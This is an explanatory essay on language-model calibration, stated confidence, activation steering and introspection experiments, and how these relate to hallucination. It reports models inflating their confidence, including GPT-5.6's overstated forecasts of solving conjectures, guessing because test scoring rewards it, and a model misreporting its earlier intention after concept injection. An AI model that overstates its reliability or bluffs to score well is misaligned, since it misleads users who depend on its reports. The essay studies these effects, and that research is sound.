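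A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods, because its probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, not whether it is true. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If a model had never encountered a person's birthday, it could give all 365 dates the same probability. Its probabilities would be well calibrated, but if it had to output a date, it would be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

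The next-token probability also has a limited role in later processing. Software picks a token and feeds it back into the network without its probability, so a token picked at 30% enters the next step the same way as one picked at 99%, although the network's earlier internal activity may carry related information. The probability is like posterior precision in that it is the sharpness of a distribution, not a separate estimate of that sharpness. Changing the temperature makes the text more or less varied without changing how the network weighed the evidence for the token being picked.

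### Measuring calibration

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can double as its confidence that B is right. Researchers compare such confidence with accuracy using the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (share of all answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten with 60% confidence, of which five are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.15. If it had given all 20 answers a confidence of 60%, the ECE would be zero, because 12 of the 20 were right, but its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this weakness of the ECE. Many studies therefore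 also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if confidence separates the two perfectly.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured the token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o on factual questions with four options. The expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest, at 0.046, when they raised the temperature to 4.1. At that temperature, a probability of 98% for one of two options falls to 72%, so the original probabilities greatly overstated how likely GPT-4o's answers were to be right. They still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90, which changing the temperature does not affect.

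### Stated confidence

A user can also ask a model how confident it is. If the model outputs "80%" after an answer, the figure seems to be about the model's own output, so it is a better candidate for self-representation than a next-token probability. As with any precision estimate, it would take a long run of wrong answers, not just one, to make the figure false.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25%. This does not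 prove that all five were badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that always gave 60% and was right 60% of the time would score 0.24. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the wording of books.

Some models were underconfident about questions that only someone who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They gave themselves a 25% chance of being right, as if they were guessing blindly, but were right much more often.

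Overconfidence was much greater when a model had to predict its success at research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks. After removing problems that were badly stated or already solved, the researchers compared its forecasts with the results for the other 87.

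| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The average forecast was 61.7%, but the success rate was 10.3%, and the ECE was 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts were still useful for choosing which problems to try. Part of the overconfidence may come from the request, because a model that could not find 100 problems with a real 50% chance of success could fill the list only by inflating some of its forecasts.

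### What post-training rewards

After pretraining, developers train models further to give useful answers, often by rewarding answers people prefer. This can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this to human raters, who often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. However, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study of models trained on human preferences in which stated confidence could be more reliable than token probabilities, so post-training can affect the two differently.

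Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They recommend stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering.

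This argument explains why a model would guess, but a model can guess without misjudging its own reliability. A student who knows she has a one in ten chance of being right should still guess if wrong answers aren't penalized. A model trained on such tests could likewise have an accurate internal signal of its own unreliability and answer anyway.

### Does confidence affect what a model does?

A model with such a signal might use it to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues asked GPT-4o their questions again with an option to abstain, and it abstained 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round, when it could not abstain, predicted when it would abstain much better than question difficulty did. It abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%.

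The researchers then altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, using a method called activation steering. They averaged its activity over 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model handled new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

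A precision estimate set too high would also make a system act on weak evidence. But the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the activity they added may have represented a readiness to answer rather than an estimate of being right. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of confidence included the fall in the probability of abstaining, which is close to the effect they were trying to explain.

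A model's stated confidence may also reflect its readiness to commit to an answer more than its reliability. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, and only later whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. In four models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. For token probabilities, the difference was about 0.02. The ratings could show such a gap even if they were noisy estimates of correctness, because the models may have used them to decide. Kumaran therefore removed what the ratings shared with the token probabilities, and the remainder still predicted the decision but was almost unrelated to correctness.

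If Kumaran is right, a rating of 90% works partly like an instruction to stand by the answer. In Pain and Mann's terms, the rating would be directive for the decision and only weakly descriptive of the model's accuracy. A high rating for a wrong answer could then be more a badly set control on the decision than a false description of the model's accuracy.

Researchers can also change stated confidence directly. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), steering raised or lowered it roughly in proportion to the steering strength. This steering was applied while the model was stating its confidence, not while it was solving the problem. In the worked example, by contrast, overestimating the signal's precision also changed the answer. A model seems to produce its stated confidence after it has weighed the evidence, so a false value would mislead users or affect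 what the model does next, but it would not have distorted the answer.

### Sharpening the output and weighing the prompt

A closer counterpart to precision would act before the model answers. In 2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* described two kinds of unit that adjust how sharp a model's output is. Entropy neurons spread the probabilities more evenly. Token-frequency neurons shift them towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. The less confident a model is, the closer its output tends to be to these frequencies, much as a listener relies more on her prior when a sound is unclear.

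Switching off an entropy neuron changed how well the small model GPT-2 predicted text, so training can adjust such neurons through their effect on the output. But training does not compare a neuron's activity with any measured error, whereas it does make that comparison for a robot's variance output. A neuron that flattens the output would also have to meet Walker and colleagues' criterion of invariance to count as an estimate of unreliability and not just a useful gain.

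A model must also weigh its prompt, which resembles the signal, against what it learned in training, which resembles the prior. If a prompt contains evidence that Rome is the capital of France, the model has to combine this with the stored fact that the capital is Paris. A model that gave a misleading prompt too much weight would answer "Rome", though the same weight would be appropriate if the user were writing a story about an imaginary France.

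Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues calculated the relative strength of the two answers across a model's layers, which they call belief dominance, and tested whether the model could report it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated the test with a simple classifier that was given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It predicted the strength of the stored answer with 50% accuracy for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models' own reports. The models could therefore have inferred their reports from the question, without access to how they had weighed the evidence. Belief dominance is also a ratio that researchers compute, so it does not show whether the network has a separate value for the reliability of the prompt, or whether a model that outputs "Rome" has overrated the prompt or underrated its own knowledge.

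### Altering a state and checking the report

Researchers can test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and keeping the question the same. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by injecting concepts, such as capital letters, into a model's activity. He subtracted the model's activity on ordinary text from its activity on text in capitals, added the difference back while the model was running, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before the concept had affected their text, so they could not have inferred it from their own words.

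In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer. When asked about it, the model said it had not meant to write the word. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model said it had meant to write it. The injection thus made the model misreport its own earlier intention.

Lindsey required an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through the model's internal processing, not through its output. He also required the report to come from a representation of the state. For example, stimulating units for "love" might make a model output "I am thinking about love" only because the word had become more likely. This explanation is less plausible when the model is asked whether it notices anything unusual, but Lindsey acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate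 such a representation.

Singh and colleagues argue that the models may only detect that something is odd. They added trials in which a prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its internal activity. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish prompts from injections. The researchers could not run the test on Claude, so the result does not directly refute Lindsey's. But they point out that a rule that simply prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold could detect injections without representing the activity as the model's own.

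The critics disagree about how much content the models detect. According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect an anomaly without identifying the concept. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found some information about the concept in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model's output denied any injection by default, although its middle layers contained signals of detection that faded in the last layers. A document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A model's report can therefore fail to reflect information that the network contains, just as a patient's reported confidence may not match her brain's precision estimate.

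*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test for confidence. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a question with the model's own answer and asked for a confidence rating. Information about confidence appeared at the line break just after the answer, before the model had to produce a rating. The researchers then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a different question. The rating fell if that question had received a low rating and rose if it had received a high one, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between questions with similar ratings did not have these effects, so the line break seems to carry confidence and not just the content of an answer. This activity also predicted ratings better than token probabilities alone did.

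These swaps show that the model's rating is based at least partly on an internal state. But the network computed that state from the question and answer, perhaps by estimating how hard such questions usually are. If so, the rating would describe the question even though it came from inside the model. In the abstention study, a summary of each question's wording predicted abstention much worse than GPT-4o's confidence did, which is some evidence against this. But the summary had only ten components and could have missed features that make a question hard.

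### Training a model to monitor itself

If existing models have no dedicated estimate of their own reliability, developers could add one. Luo and Jho (2026), in *Predictive metacognition*, borrow from predictive processing and train a model to predict its own success along with the next token. They add a second term to the loss:

total loss = text loss + 0.1 × confidence loss

If c is the predicted chance that the whole answer is correct, the confidence loss is −ln c when the answer is correct and −ln(1 − c) when it is not. If seven in ten answers of a certain kind are correct, their average loss is lowest at c = 0.7. Like a robot's variance output, c would then have a correct value and a process that moves it toward that value.

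The training data only partly fit this design. Luo and Jho used 4,000 examples, many of them synthetic questions whose confidence level depended on the type of question. A question about the formula for water had a level of 0.95. One about next year's stock market had a level of 0.1, although the supplied answer, that nobody can predict the market with certainty, is true. A model could learn from such examples to report low confidence in forecasts without learning anything about its own accuracy.

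The gains were also small. Training reduced the expected calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 0.252 to 0.224, whereas adjusting the temperature of the untrained model reduced it to 0.107 but worsened its Brier score. The trained model's average confidence was 63% and its accuracy 85%. If both figures come from the same questions, the model was underconfident, slightly more so than before training, although Luo and Jho present their method as a remedy for overconfidence. They did not alter the model's internal states to test whether its confidence would change too, so their results don't show that it monitors itself.

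### False text without a false estimate

Kalai and colleagues warn that a language model's confident falsehoods, though called hallucinations, are fundamentally different from the voices some patients hear. Many false outputs have causes unrelated to any estimate of reliability. For example, a model may repeat a mistake from its training text. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 gave answers such as 2 or 3, perhaps because models receive words as tokens rather than letters. A related model that spelled the word out first got the right answer.

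*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right about every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors of fact are still avoidable, since a system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise output "I don't know". Such a system would need to recognise which questions it can answer, but this would not enable it to answer the rest.

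On the strong-prior account of hallucinations, a precision estimate helps create a hallucinated voice, so correcting the estimate should make the voice fade. Correcting a language model's confidence about a birthday it doesn't know could at most make it decline to answer. The steering experiment on Gemma 3 27B illustrates this difference. Wrong answers rose from about 14% of all questions under the strongest push towards low confidence to 43% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell only from 59% to 54%, so most of the extra mistakes came from questions on which it would otherwise have abstained.
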